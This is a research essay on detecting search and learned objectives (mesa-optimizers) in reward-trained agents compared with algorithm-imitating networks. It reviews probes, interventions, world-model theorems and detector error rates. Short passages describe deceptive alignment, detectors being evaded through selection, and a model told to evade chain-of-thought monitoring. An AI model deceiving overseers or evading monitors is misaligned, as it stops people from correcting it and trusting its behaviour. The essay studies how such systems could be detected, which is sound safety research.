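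A trace from another maze can't contain the search for this one, so these networks must have found their paths in some other way. They may have worked out the path while writing the plan. They may also have used the activations at the thousands of trace tokens as working space, regardless of what the trace contained. In a smaller experiment, shuffling only some of the traces lowered accuracy, while shuffling all of them restored it. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistent traces matter more than correct ones.

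However, the shuffled networks don't show that a network trained on correct traces doesn't use them, because the two kinds of network might solve mazes differently. To test a single network, a researcher could edit its trace while the network is writing it. On the three-node graph, changing the written cost of $b$ from 1 to 3 raises the total through $b$ to 5, so A\* would switch to the direct edge. If the network's plan depends on its trace, the plan should switch too. This would be an interchange intervention on text, and it needs no map $\phi$ to locate the variable because the variable is written in the trace.

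Results for a language model pretrained on ordinary text point the other way. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A\* traces written as English sentences. Two of the other test sets came from a depth-first generator, which makes long corridors, and a "drunkard's walk", which makes open caves.

| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk |
|---|---|---|---|
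| Plans only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces and plans | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Shuffled traces and plans | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

Valmeekam and colleagues seem too generous in regarding these results as largely consistent with their main finding. Shuffled traces were no better than plans alone on any of these three sets. Correct traces added 21 points on the depth-first mazes, and every correct plan there followed a valid trace. This is only one model, which may have seen maze problems before. But the models people use are also pretrained, so it is probably a better guide to them than networks trained from scratch on mazes.

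The experiments therefore show that a network can write out an algorithm's steps without using them to compute its answer, but they don't show that this is typical.

### Rewarding the plan changes the trace

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained their networks further with a reward for correct plans, using a method called GRPO. It samples several answers to each problem, 16 in this case, and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The network trained on correct Searchformer-style traces changed as follows on new mazes of that type:

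| Checkpoint | Correct plans | Valid traces among correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| 70 | 82.4% | 65.3% |
| 140 | 89.1% | 43.4% |

The Wilson network also improved, from 79.9% to 89.6%, but its traces stayed about 98% valid. So reward can break the link between the trace and the algorithm, but doesn't always. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper on the same experiments, argues that there was little reason to expect better traces, because the reward didn't depend on them.

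An invalid trace may still be meaningful. In the Searchformer-style network, the share of responses whose first error was closing a node that was not open rose from 18% to 40%, while malformed text became less common. The network may still have been searching, but in an abbreviated form that skipped bookkeeping the reward did not require. The checking program can't distinguish an abbreviated search from nonsense, but editing the trace could.

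OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models of late 2026, is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes largely from tests in which GPT-6 Astra was told to evade monitoring.

### When a final-answer reward teaches step-by-step traversal

Some tasks require a model to write intermediate steps, and rewarding its final answer can teach it to write the right ones. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a task with two separate chains of $n$ nodes. The input lists the edges in any order and names a starting node. The network writes one node after another until it writes the last node of either chain. The reward is 1 if that node ends the chain containing the starting node, and 0 otherwise.

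Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this task for every chain length in a single step. But the reward doesn't require an efficient method, since a network that wanders back and forth along the right chain until it happens to reach the end also earns almost the full reward.

Whether training finds the direct method depends on the share of easy problems, which Ran-Milo and colleagues call the simplicity mass. If $Q(i)$ is the share of training problems that start at the $i$-th node of a chain, the simplicity mass for distance $s$ is

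$$c = \sum_{i=n-s}^{n-1} Q(i),$$

the share of problems that start at most $s$ steps from the end. With 100 nodes and $s = 3$, these are the problems that start at node 97, 98 or 99. If $c$ is above zero for some fixed $s$, training produces a network that steps forward with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ at every step, wherever it starts. The training time needed grows in proportion to $n^2/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$. If instead every problem starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the network's behaviour hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

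The proof shows why easy problems matter. Let $h$ be the probability that the network makes at least one long jump, meaning a move that changes its distance from the end by two or more. After such a jump, it is equally likely to finish on either chain. Its chance of success is therefore

$$S = (1 - h)\,\bar{S} + \tfrac{1}{2}h,$$

where $\bar{S}$ is its chance of success if it makes no long jump. Suppose an untrained network has a 10% chance of a long jump at each step and otherwise moves forward. From three steps away, it avoids long jumps with probability $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ and succeeds 86% of the time. From 50 steps away, it avoids them with probability of only about 0.005, and its success rate is 50.3%. The reward is then almost a coin toss, so it gives training hardly any information about which steps were good.

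The theorem covers a simplified transformer with one layer, in which only the attention weights change. Its positive half also assumes there are no problems of intermediate difficulty, which Ran-Milo and colleagues think is an artefact of the proof. A more important assumption is that the network starts with a slight preference for stepping forward rather than backward. This preference stands for what a language model has learned before reward training. In this account, reward strengthens a weak tendency the network already has.

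Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they rewarded for solving systems of arithmetic equations. On problems of complexity 15, it scored 52.9% after training only on problems that hard and 96.2% after training on an even mix of complexities 1 to 15. A mix of complexities 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, although none of its problems were as hard as the test problems. Training only on very simple problems also failed. A language model labelled 100 correct solutions to problems whose equations formed a single chain, and it classified 98 of them as tracing the chain backwards and then computing the values forwards.

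Networks trained without reward also need suitable data. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a simplified transformer that predicts whether nodes are connected. With $L$ layers, it can handle graphs up to $3^L$ steps across, or nine steps for two layers. If most training graphs are within that limit, it learns a correct algorithm. Training on larger graphs pushes it towards a heuristic based on how many neighbours each node has.

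Following a chain is not search, though, because each node has only one successor, so there are no alternatives to compare. These theorems show how reward can produce a step-by-step algorithm, but not that it produces a planner.

### Labels and reward on the same model

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised and reward training on one model and one task. A one-layer transformer has to write a path between two nodes of a 100-node graph. The graph never changes and is not part of the input, so the network has to learn it from example paths. It first trains on random paths between about a fifth of the node pairs, then continues with either supervised or reward training.

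Wang and colleagues assume that the network's next step depends only on the target node $t$ and the current node $m$, which the attention patterns of their trained networks support. The best solution under supervised training is then to copy the frequencies in the data:

$$P(k \mid t, m) = \frac{N_{t,m,k}}{\sum_{k'} N_{t,m,k'}}$$

Here $N_{t,m,k}$ counts how often $k$ came next when the target was $t$ and the current node was $m$. If seven of ten example paths from $s$ to $a$ go through $b$ first, the network chooses $b$ 70% of the time. The network could output anything for a combination of $t$ and $m$ that never occurred.

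They prove that when the reward is 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise, the policy-gradient loss equals the supervised loss on the correct paths the network has just produced, because the reward only weights each path's log-probability. The advantage of reward therefore comes from exploration. The network finds valid paths missing from the original examples, trains on them, and does better on new pairs of nodes.

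Reward also made the paths less varied, even after the network solved every training pair. Because this loss of variety is a side effect of training, a network that always takes the same one of several valid routes has not necessarily compared them and chosen the best.

Neither version needs to search. A table with one entry for each pair of target and current node could produce the same behavior, and reward training fills in more of the table. Better performance after reward training is therefore weak evidence of learned search, at least when the environment stays the same.

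### What reward adds to a pretrained model

In larger models, researchers have asked whether reward creates new computation or teaches a model to use its existing computation at better times. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues compared reasoning models with their base models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences of a model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories. For each category, they trained a steering vector, a direction that induces that kind of reasoning when added to the base model's activations.

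They then built a hybrid. The base model writes the text, but wherever the reasoning model would choose a different next token, the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add. They measured how much of the difference in accuracy the hybrid recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{hybrid}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{reasoning}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

For four models trained by reward alone, average recovery was about 76% on three sets of mathematics problems, with steering on only 5% to 12% of tokens. Recovery was 11% for four models trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, and about 20% for QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones.

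This is a plausible reading, but the comparison is not as clean as Wang and colleagues' experiment. The study includes both reward-trained and imitation-trained models at only two sizes, 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. The two at 32 billion started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, but different teams trained them on different data. The hybrid also runs the reasoning model to decide when to steer and which vector to use. If training on reward had produced a planner that decides when to backtrack, the hybrid would benefit from it, and the method would classify the planner's contribution as timing. The 76% figure therefore doesn't rule out new search inside the reward-trained model.

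*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) avoids this problem because it doesn't need the fully trained model to determine when to steer. It trains a single steering vector at one layer, and for many choices of layer this recovers a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning. A fixed vector adds the same numbers on every problem, so it can't contain a search procedure. Any search by the steered model must therefore rely mostly on machinery the model had before the vector was added.

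A third possibility is that training connects an old representation to a new behaviour. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) derives a direction from a base model's activations and adds it to those of a model fine-tuned for reasoning, which then backtracks more. Adding the same direction to the base model does not have this effect. If a probe found the direction in both models, that would suggest fine-tuning had changed nothing, although only the fine-tuned model uses the direction to start backtracking.

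### Search within a forward pass

The best evidence of search inside a transformer comes from small networks trained to give the correct next step. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave networks a directed graph without loops, a start node and a goal, and trained them to name the next node on a path to the goal. The choice of training graphs mattered here too. Randomly generated graphs rarely require looking more than a step or two ahead, and networks trained on them failed when they had to look further. A six-layer network trained on graphs designed to defeat simple heuristics was almost always right.

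Saparov and colleagues proposed that the network stores, at each node's position, the set of nodes reachable from it, and that each layer merges these sets. In a chain 1–2–3–4–5, node 1 might first hold {1, 2}. It merges this with node 2's set, {2, 3}, to get {1, 2, 3}. The next layer merges that with node 3's set, which by then is {3, 4, 5}, so node 1 holds the whole chain. The distance covered can double with each layer. The network does this for every node at once, so the method is parallel, like those that answer-only training produced for sorting.

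To test the proposal, the researchers set individual attention weights to zero or to a large value and recorded which changes affected the answer. They then altered parts of the input to learn what information each important attention step relied on, and joined the steps into a graph of the computation. In the trained networks, this graph contained an unbroken series of merges from start to goal for almost all examples. The method did not find the algorithm in an untrained network used as a control.

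The method discards attention steps that don't fit the proposed algorithm, so it can show that the network uses merging but not that it uses nothing else. Saparov and colleagues say the network may use other heuristics on some examples. After training on problems that required looking up to 12 steps ahead, the network could solve those requiring 13 or 14 but no more. Larger graphs were much harder to learn, and neither larger networks nor writing out a depth-first search overcame this difficulty.

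This network comes closer to search than one that follows a single chain, since it explores many branches and picks a step that leads to the goal. But it was trained with a correct label for every example, and the goal was included in the input. It therefore doesn't show that training on reward would produce the same algorithm or give the network an objective of its own.

### Planning ahead in rhymed verse

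Researchers can use poetry to test whether ordinary language models plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes the best-known test of this kind, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic carried out in 2025. Given a line that ends with "grab it", a model could write the next line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose "rabbit" first and write towards it. When Lindsey's team suppressed the model's internal features for "rabbit", its output changed, so those features had a causal effect.

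*What's the plan?* (2026) divides the planning of a rhyme into forward planning, in which the model represents the rhyme before reaching it, and backward planning, in which that representation shapes the words leading up to it. It reports evidence of such planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, based on steering at particular positions.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) measures the backward part by steering a model towards a different rhyme and counting how many tokens the new line shares with the original before they diverge. Random sampling also makes lines diverge, so it is the baseline. Steering changed the intermediate words more than sampling did in models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, but not in those with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion.

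Ma and Rui (2026) reach a more sceptical conclusion in *Where's the Plan?*. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, linear probes could read the coming rhyme at the break between the two lines, and more clearly in larger models. But activation patching at the line break had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B, where five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the model's capacity to pass on the rhyme at that point. The other models kept using the rhyme word in the first line, although the same information was present at the break.

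These findings may be compatible. Steering can impose a strong signal that the model would not normally produce, so it shows what the model can respond to. Patching in a value from another run is better evidence of what the model normally uses. The studies also measure different things, so it's hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the difference between steering and patching.

None of these tests shows a model composing several possible lines and choosing between them. Committing to a rhyme and writing towards it is planning in a useful sense, but a model can do this without comparing alternatives, as search requires. The planning may not come from reward, since anticipating the rhyme also helps a model trained to predict poems.

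### How the three lessons fare

Recovering the algorithm works less well here than it did for Sokoban. Saparov and colleagues found a search algorithm, but in a tiny network trained with labels on one task. In pretrained models, researchers have recovered only parts, such as five attention heads or a direction for backtracking. A written search is only a proposed high-level model, which researchers have to test like any other, even though it looks like a complete algorithm. There is more reason to expect the text to matter when a task is too long for a single forward pass, but the task's length doesn't show which of the written steps the answer depends on.

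What algorithm-imitating networks show about how variables are stored applies partly to language models. Small transformers store facts about a node at that node's position, as earlier path-finding networks often did, and a language model writing verse represents the rhyme at the line break. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), adding or subtracting directions in models' activations made them backtrack, express uncertainty or test examples more or less often. Those models had learned from another model's written reasoning, so the result is only indirect evidence about models trained with reward. A language model can also keep a variable in its text, or in activations at unrelated tokens, as the networks trained on shuffled traces may have done, so reading only the words or only the activations at the final token could miss it.

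Of the lessons from algorithm-imitating networks, the warnings about false claims apply best to language models. In most of Ma and Rui's models, a rhyme that could be decoded had almost no causal effect. Similarly, the Sokoban probes for the agent's own movements predicted those movements well but could barely be used to control them. Language models add a new source of error, because a chain of thought can look like the trace of a known algorithm when the model reached the answer another way. However, the base model is usually still available, so researchers can more easily run the same test before and after reward training to check whether the search they attribute to reward was already there.

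## Differences in training signal that break the inference for detecting mesa-optimizers

A detector for mesa-optimizers built from probes and interchange interventions could give the right answer on every algorithm imitator researchers try and still fail on an outcome-trained agent. It can report a mesa-optimizer where there is none (a false detection) or overlook a real one (a missed detection). A correct detection requires finding both search and an internal objective. Several differences between the training signals make errors more likely on agents than on imitators.

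### No reference algorithm

With an imitator, researchers know which high-level model to test before they look inside the network. With an agent they have to guess, so the detector works only if the agent's algorithm is among the candidates. If it isn't, the detector will probably miss it. Something close to this happened when Taufeeque and colleagues first studied the Sokoban network and missed its competing plans.

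Adding more candidates raises the risk of a false detection. Suppose each wrong model has a 5% chance of passing the tests by luck, independently of the others. A researcher who tries 20 wrong models will then see at least one of them pass with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

An imitator is trained to copy a known algorithm, so researchers can test the network against that algorithm alone. With an outcome-trained agent, they may have to try 20 candidate algorithms, and one could match by chance. A false-positive rate measured on imitators doesn't account for this risk. Non-linear alignment maps increase it because they can match almost any algorithm to a network.

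Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, raise two related worries about methods that look inside agents. Researchers supply at least some of the labels, such as the board states a probe should look for, so it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent, the probe or both together. They also think intervention tests risk circular reasoning. An agent passes such a test if it adapts sensibly when somebody edits its representation of the world, and in their view, expecting this comes close to assuming that the agent has a causal model of the world.

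The worry about labels is serious, but having a reference algorithm relieves much of it. The circularity objection seems overstated, because an agent can fail the test. The Sokoban agent mostly failed it when researchers intervened using the 2024 probe for the agent's own movements.

### Search without a learned objective

A network that imitates breadth-first search has no objective it could have learned wrongly. It receives the source node as input and applies the same spreading rule to every graph. A network that imitates Bellman-Ford compares distances, but its designers chose that criterion and the labels train the network to use it. Researchers can therefore use these imitators to validate tools that detect search, but not tools that detect goals.

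A detector that treats finding search and finding an objective as one problem can produce false positives or false negatives. If it counts search as sufficient, it will mislabel a planner without a separate objective as a mesa-optimizer. The Sokoban network may be such a planner, since nobody has found values in it that are separate from its plans. If the detector looks for an objective and finds none, the network may still have one, because nobody has shown that the detector can find objectives.

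Watching an agent is not enough to tell whether it is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective, which a network uses to choose its outputs, from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from those outputs. Every system has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, because whatever a system does is optimal for the objective of doing exactly that.

On the three-node graph, an agent that goes from $s$ to $b$ to $a$ might be minimising distance, or it might prefer routes through $b$ or routes with more steps. Lengthening the edge $b$–$a$ from 2 to 5 makes the detour's total length 6, compared with 4 for the direct edge. An agent that minimises distance would switch to the direct edge, but an agent with either of the other preferences would not. Distinguishing those two preferences requires a different graph. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier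 result of this kind, that an observer can fully determine an agent's reward function only by seeing its optimal behaviour in several environments.

Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. So even on their account, a system that searches may not have a goal worth worrying about.

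Researchers could test goal-finding tools on imitators built to have known goals. They could, for example, train some networks on traces from a planner that heads for the nearest door and others on traces from a planner that heads for the nearest red object, without ever including the goal in the input. The tool would have to identify each network's goal using only mazes in which the nearest red object is the nearest door, so that both planners take the same route. However, training on traces might store the goal in a more readable form than training on reward would.

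### Direct and amortised optimization

Reward training strengthens whatever computation produced successful actions. That computation might be a search, a set of stored heuristics, or a short search that relies on heuristics where it stops.

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers useful terms for this. A direct optimizer works out its answer when it meets a new situation. If $U(x, a)$ is the score of action $a$ in situation $x$, it computes

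$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a U(x, a).$$

A chess program that builds a tree of possible moves from the current position works roughly like this. An amortised optimizer does most of the work beforehand. Training fits a function $f_\phi$ that maps situations to good answers,

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_{(x,a) \in D} \ell\big(f_\phi(x),\ a\big),$$

where $D$ is a set of situations paired with good answers and $\ell$ penalises departures from them. At run time, the system only has to evaluate $f_{\phi^*}(x)$. The name comes from spreading a cost over many uses, since the function is expensive to find but cheap to apply. Reward training has no ready-made $D$, so it improves the function from returns instead.

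On the three-node graph, a direct optimizer adds 1 and 2, compares the sum with 4 and goes to $b$. An amortized optimizer might have learned to take the shorter edge from $s$. That rule also leads to $b$, but it would give the wrong answer if $b$–$a$ had length 5. The rule still earns nearly the full reward in training if short first edges usually lead to short routes there.

A reader's comment on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* gives an example from language models. Developers can have a model write many answers, score each with a separate reward model and keep the best, which is direct optimization. They can also train the model against the same scores until its first attempt is usually good, which is amortised optimization because the work of finding good answers is done during training.

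In these terms, a mesa-optimizer is a direct optimizer formed inside an amortised one. The post argues that a direct optimizer is difficult to form within a single forward pass, which has a fixed length and no support for branching. A commenter replies that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs. The networks in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* are some evidence for the commenter's view, because they explored many branches at once in a single pass through a few layers.

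Mixtures of search and learned heuristics are also likely. The post points out that game-playing systems such as AlphaGo often add a learned value estimate to their search so that they don't have to explore every branch to the end. An outcome-trained agent might similarly search two steps ahead and then rely on learned heuristics. A detector that looks for all the steps of breadth-first search could miss this partial search.

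False detections are probably the bigger problem. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) describes agents trained on random 10 × 10 mazes with a mix of evolution and reinforcement learning. The agents kept their memory after reaching a goal, and their routes became nearly optimal on later trials in the same maze. The improvement looks like planning on an internal map, but the paper cautions that quick success does not show whether an agent encodes spatial relationships or relies on memorized patterns.

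Imitators take shortcuts too, as the sorting and reachability networks did, but a detector's false-positive rate depends on which non-searching networks researchers test it on. A sorting network is easy to tell apart from a maze planner, but a set of maze heuristics is much harder to distinguish when training has refined it until it nearly always picks the same moves as the planner. A detector that passes the first test may still mistake those heuristics for search.

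### States and computing time that the agent chooses

Designers decide which graphs an imitator trains on, while an agent's own policy affects which states it trains on. The two training objectives can be written as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell(x; \theta)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big].$$

Here $D$ is a fixed distribution of training examples, $\tau$ is an episode, $R(\tau)$ is its return and $p_\theta$ is the distribution of episodes that the agent produces with weights $\theta$. Changing the weights changes $p_\theta$ but not $D$.

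A detector validated on imitators depends on test inputs that resemble the network's training inputs. If an agent plans only when its stored routes fail, a researcher who tests it on ordinary mazes will miss the planning. False detections are also possible, because a competent agent may visit a narrow range of states in which stored responses and real search produce the same moves, so testing on those states can't distinguish them.

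Results from Ran-Milo and colleagues and from *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* show that training data can determine which algorithm a network learns. In both studies, the researchers chose the distribution of problems. But an agent that influences its own data might move between conditions that favour search and conditions that don't during training.

Some agents also influence how long they compute, as the Sokoban agents did by walking in loops and language models do by writing more text. A detector that reads the activations after a fixed number of rounds may read them before the plan exists and miss it. Researchers can reduce this risk by reading the activations on every round until the agent does something irreversible.

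### Internals that are hard to read

Training could also favour internals that are hard to read. Hubinger and colleagues describe deceptive alignment, in which a capable mesa-optimizer behaves as if it shared the training objective although it has a different one. If developers kept only the networks that passed a detector, they could select for mesa-optimizers that the detector misses. Ordinary imitators are not selected this way, so a detector's success on them is no evidence that it would catch these mesa-optimizers.

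### Evidence that some lessons should carry over

Results from imitators can still be relevant to agents despite these differences. Gradient descent trains both kinds of network, and they often share an architecture. If the architecture causes a network to store facts about a square at that square's position, changing the training signal may not affect this much. The updates can also be closely related, since Wang and colleagues proved that rewarding valid paths can amount to supervised training on the network's own successes.

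Reward can also produce an algorithm that people can recognize. The chain-following networks of Ran-Milo and colleagues are one example, but those networks had no alternatives to compare. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an interactive search algorithm can emerge in a transformer agent with only a sparse reward at the end as supervision. This is good evidence that outcome training can lead to search, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary agents or whether a detector built on imitators would find the search.

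### The world-model theorem

The most general argument for transfer comes from a theorem by Richens and colleagues. They argue that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of long-term goals must have learned a model of its environment, however it was trained.

The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Let $P(s' \mid s, a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities stay fixed over time, and the agent can reach every state from every other. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

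Suppose that for every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then compute an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

$$\big|\hat{P} - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a door that opens on 70% of attempts and a maximum depth of 101, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and at most 0.092 for an agent that is only guaranteed to succeed half as often as the best possible agent. Even an unreliable agent must therefore encode an accurate model if it is competent at long enough goals.

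Suppose the agent will try the door ten times. The proof lets it choose between aiming for at most $r$ openings and aiming for more than $r$, and its first action shows which it has chosen. The chance of more than six openings is 65%, so when $r = 6$ a perfect agent aims for more than six. The chance of more than seven is only 38%, so when $r = 7$ it aims for at most seven. An observer can infer from this switch that the door opens between roughly 65% and 74% of the time, and more attempts narrow the range.

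*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that simpler bets are enough. For example, the agent might have to choose between a run of openings and a run of failures. If the chance of an opening is 70%, three openings in a row have a 34.3% chance, one failure has a 30% chance, and four openings in a row have a 24.0% chance. A perfect agent therefore prefers three openings to one failure, and one failure to four openings. From those two choices, we can infer that the probability of an opening is between about 0.68 and 0.72. With bets like these, the agent has to be competent at far fewer goals, and the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

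Cifuentes also extends the original argument to agents that act partly at random, if $\delta$ is below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. Another extension covers environments the agent can't fully observe.

The theorem could help with the missing reference algorithm by giving researchers a way to measure how often probes miss information that an agent encodes. Researchers could estimate the transition probabilities from the agent's choices and then look for the same information in its activations. The agent computes its choices from its activations, so if the choices encode a transition probability, the activations must encode it too. If a probe fails to find it, the probe is designed for the wrong format or applied to the wrong part of the network.

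But finding a world model in an agent doesn't show that the agent is a mesa-optimizer. The theorem applies to any sufficiently competent agent, including a lookup table that stores the right action for every history and goal. The table encodes the transition probabilities but never searches. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem proves a model is present in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. The theorem also doesn't address learned objectives, because its agents receive their goals as inputs.

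The theorem is also limited by its need for many goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an agent that is optimal for a single reward function. Under its assumptions, learning which policy is optimal provides $N \log_2 m$ bits of information about an environment with $N$ states and $m$ actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas describing the environment takes $20 \times 5 \times 19 = 1{,}900$ independent transition probabilities. A Sokoban agent trained on one reward is much closer to this single-reward case than to the agents in the theorem.

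Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent may need no world model if it is optimal only for goals about the very next state. It has to know which action is most likely to reach the goal, but not how likely that action is to work. An observer of such an agent can't narrow down any transition probability.

Cifuentes explains that the extension to partly observed environments is weaker than it first appears. After its first action, the optimal agent in the proof can move at random, so its only reasoning is calculating which bet is more likely to win. The goals also refer to hidden states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking time might make the result false, and the Sokoban agents receive a penalty for every step.

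Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's main condition. The estimated probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is encouraging, since real agents will also have gaps in their abilities. But the agents learned from trajectories generated by a random policy, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent's own choices determine its training data.

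### Error rates that do not carry over

A hypothetical example shows how much damage these differences could do. Suppose that 10% of a group of outcome-trained agents are mesa-optimizers. On imitators, the detector has found 95% of the networks with the target property (its sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 5% of the others (its false-positive rate). If $\pi$ is the share of mesa-optimizers, $q$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate, the probability that a flagged agent really is a mesa-optimizer is

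$$P(\text{mesa-optimizer} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{q\pi}{q\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.095}{0.095 + 0.045} \approx 68\%.$$

Now suppose that on agents the true sensitivity is 50% and the true false-positive rate is 20%. For 1,000 agents, the expected results are as follows:

| Hypothetical result | With the rates from imitators | With the rates on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mesa-optimizers flagged, out of 100 | 95 | 50 |
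| Other agents flagged, out of 900 | 45 | 180 |
| Chance of a mesa-optimizer after a positive | 68% | 22% |
| Chance of a mesa-optimizer after a negative | 0.6% | 6.5% |

The detector is still informative, since a positive result raises the probability from 10% to 22% and a negative result lowers it to 6.5%. The danger is that researchers would report 68% and 0.6% instead. Reporting 0.6% is probably the worse mistake, because a developer might deploy an agent because of a negative result when the real risk is about eleven times the reported one.

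Missed detections mainly make negative results less reliable, while false detections mainly make positive results less reliable. If only the sensitivity fell to 50%, an agent that tested positive would still have a 53% chance of being a mesa-optimizer, but the chance after a negative result would rise to 5.5%. If only the false-positive rate rose to 20%, the chance after a negative result would stay at 0.7%, but the chance after a positive result would be only 35%. A researcher who wants to clear agents as safe should therefore worry most about hidden or unfamiliar forms of search, while one who wants to show that mesa-optimizers exist should worry most about heuristics that resemble search.

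The 10% starting figure is also invented, and nobody knows the real share. If it were 1%, a positive result would have a 16% chance of being correct using the rates for imitators, and a 2.5% chance using the rates for agents.

### An experiment that isolates the training signal

To learn whether the error rates really change, researchers would have to vary the training signal and keep everything else the same. They could take one recurrent network, with the same starting weights and the same set of mazes, and train copies of it in different ways:

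| Training signal | What the network learns from | Which states it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | Every step of a shortest-path algorithm, and the best route | Mazes the researchers chose |
| Final paths | The best route | Mazes the researchers chose |
| Expert actions | The best next move | Squares the expert visits |
| Expert actions on the agent's states | The best next move | Squares the reward-trained copy visited |
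| Reward | A score for each episode | Squares it visits itself |

The fourth row separates two changes that normally happen together. The two copies trained on expert actions get the same kind of label, so comparing them shows the effect of the states. Comparing the fourth copy with the reward-trained one shows the effect of replacing labels with a score, because both learn from the same squares.

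Every copy should have the same decoders for intermediate variables, with the decoder loss switched off where the training signal provides no labels. Otherwise, differences in architecture could look like effects of the training signal. Researchers should compare the copies at equal success rates as well as after equal amounts of training, since a weak agent may lack search only because it hasn't learned the task yet.

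The detector needs non-searching controls that succeed at the same task. In mazes without loops, for example, an agent can reach the exit by keeping one hand on the wall. Networks trained to imitate this rule would solve mazes without comparing routes, which would make them a harder test than sorting networks. Other controls could store the routes through a small, fixed set of mazes. If a detector makes no false detections on 20 controls, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit below 5% would take 59 controls without an error.

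Researchers should choose their high-level models before looking inside any reward-trained copy. These could include search from the start, from the goal or from both ends, as well as wall-following and stored routes. Researchers should also use only the copies trained on traces to fix the kind of alignment map and the score that counts as a detection. They would then run the unchanged detector on the other copies and on mazes larger than those in training.

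The hardest problem is that nobody knows for certain whether the reward-trained copy searches, so the experiment can't measure error rates on it directly. It would help to test the detector on reward-trained networks where the answer is known. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, an agent whose designers built a tree search into the network itself. If a detector finds no search in TreeQN, it has missed a known case in a reward-trained agent. For a case where search is known to be absent, researchers could train an agent that has no memory and sees only the adjacent squares, so it lacks the information to compare routes. Neither control is ideal, because built-in search may be easier to detect than learned search, and an agent that sees so little is easy to classify correctly.

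A limited search found no study that compares the internals of one network across these training signals. The closest match is *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments* (2016). It trained a convolutional network by reinforcement learning in simulated mazes, and trained a nearly identical one for the same number of updates to predict an A\* planner's actions from the same images. But the supervised network, trained on 160,000 labelled examples, served only as a performance baseline, so the paper compared how well the networks navigated, not how they did it.

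If the detector passed the controls and its scores stayed about the same from the traces row to the reward row, researchers would have good reason to trust it on similar maze agents. A drop between traces and final paths would suggest that the detector had relied on labelled steps. A drop only at the reward row would suggest that training on reward had caused it, and researchers would have to work out whether the agent had stopped searching or the detector had stopped finding the search.
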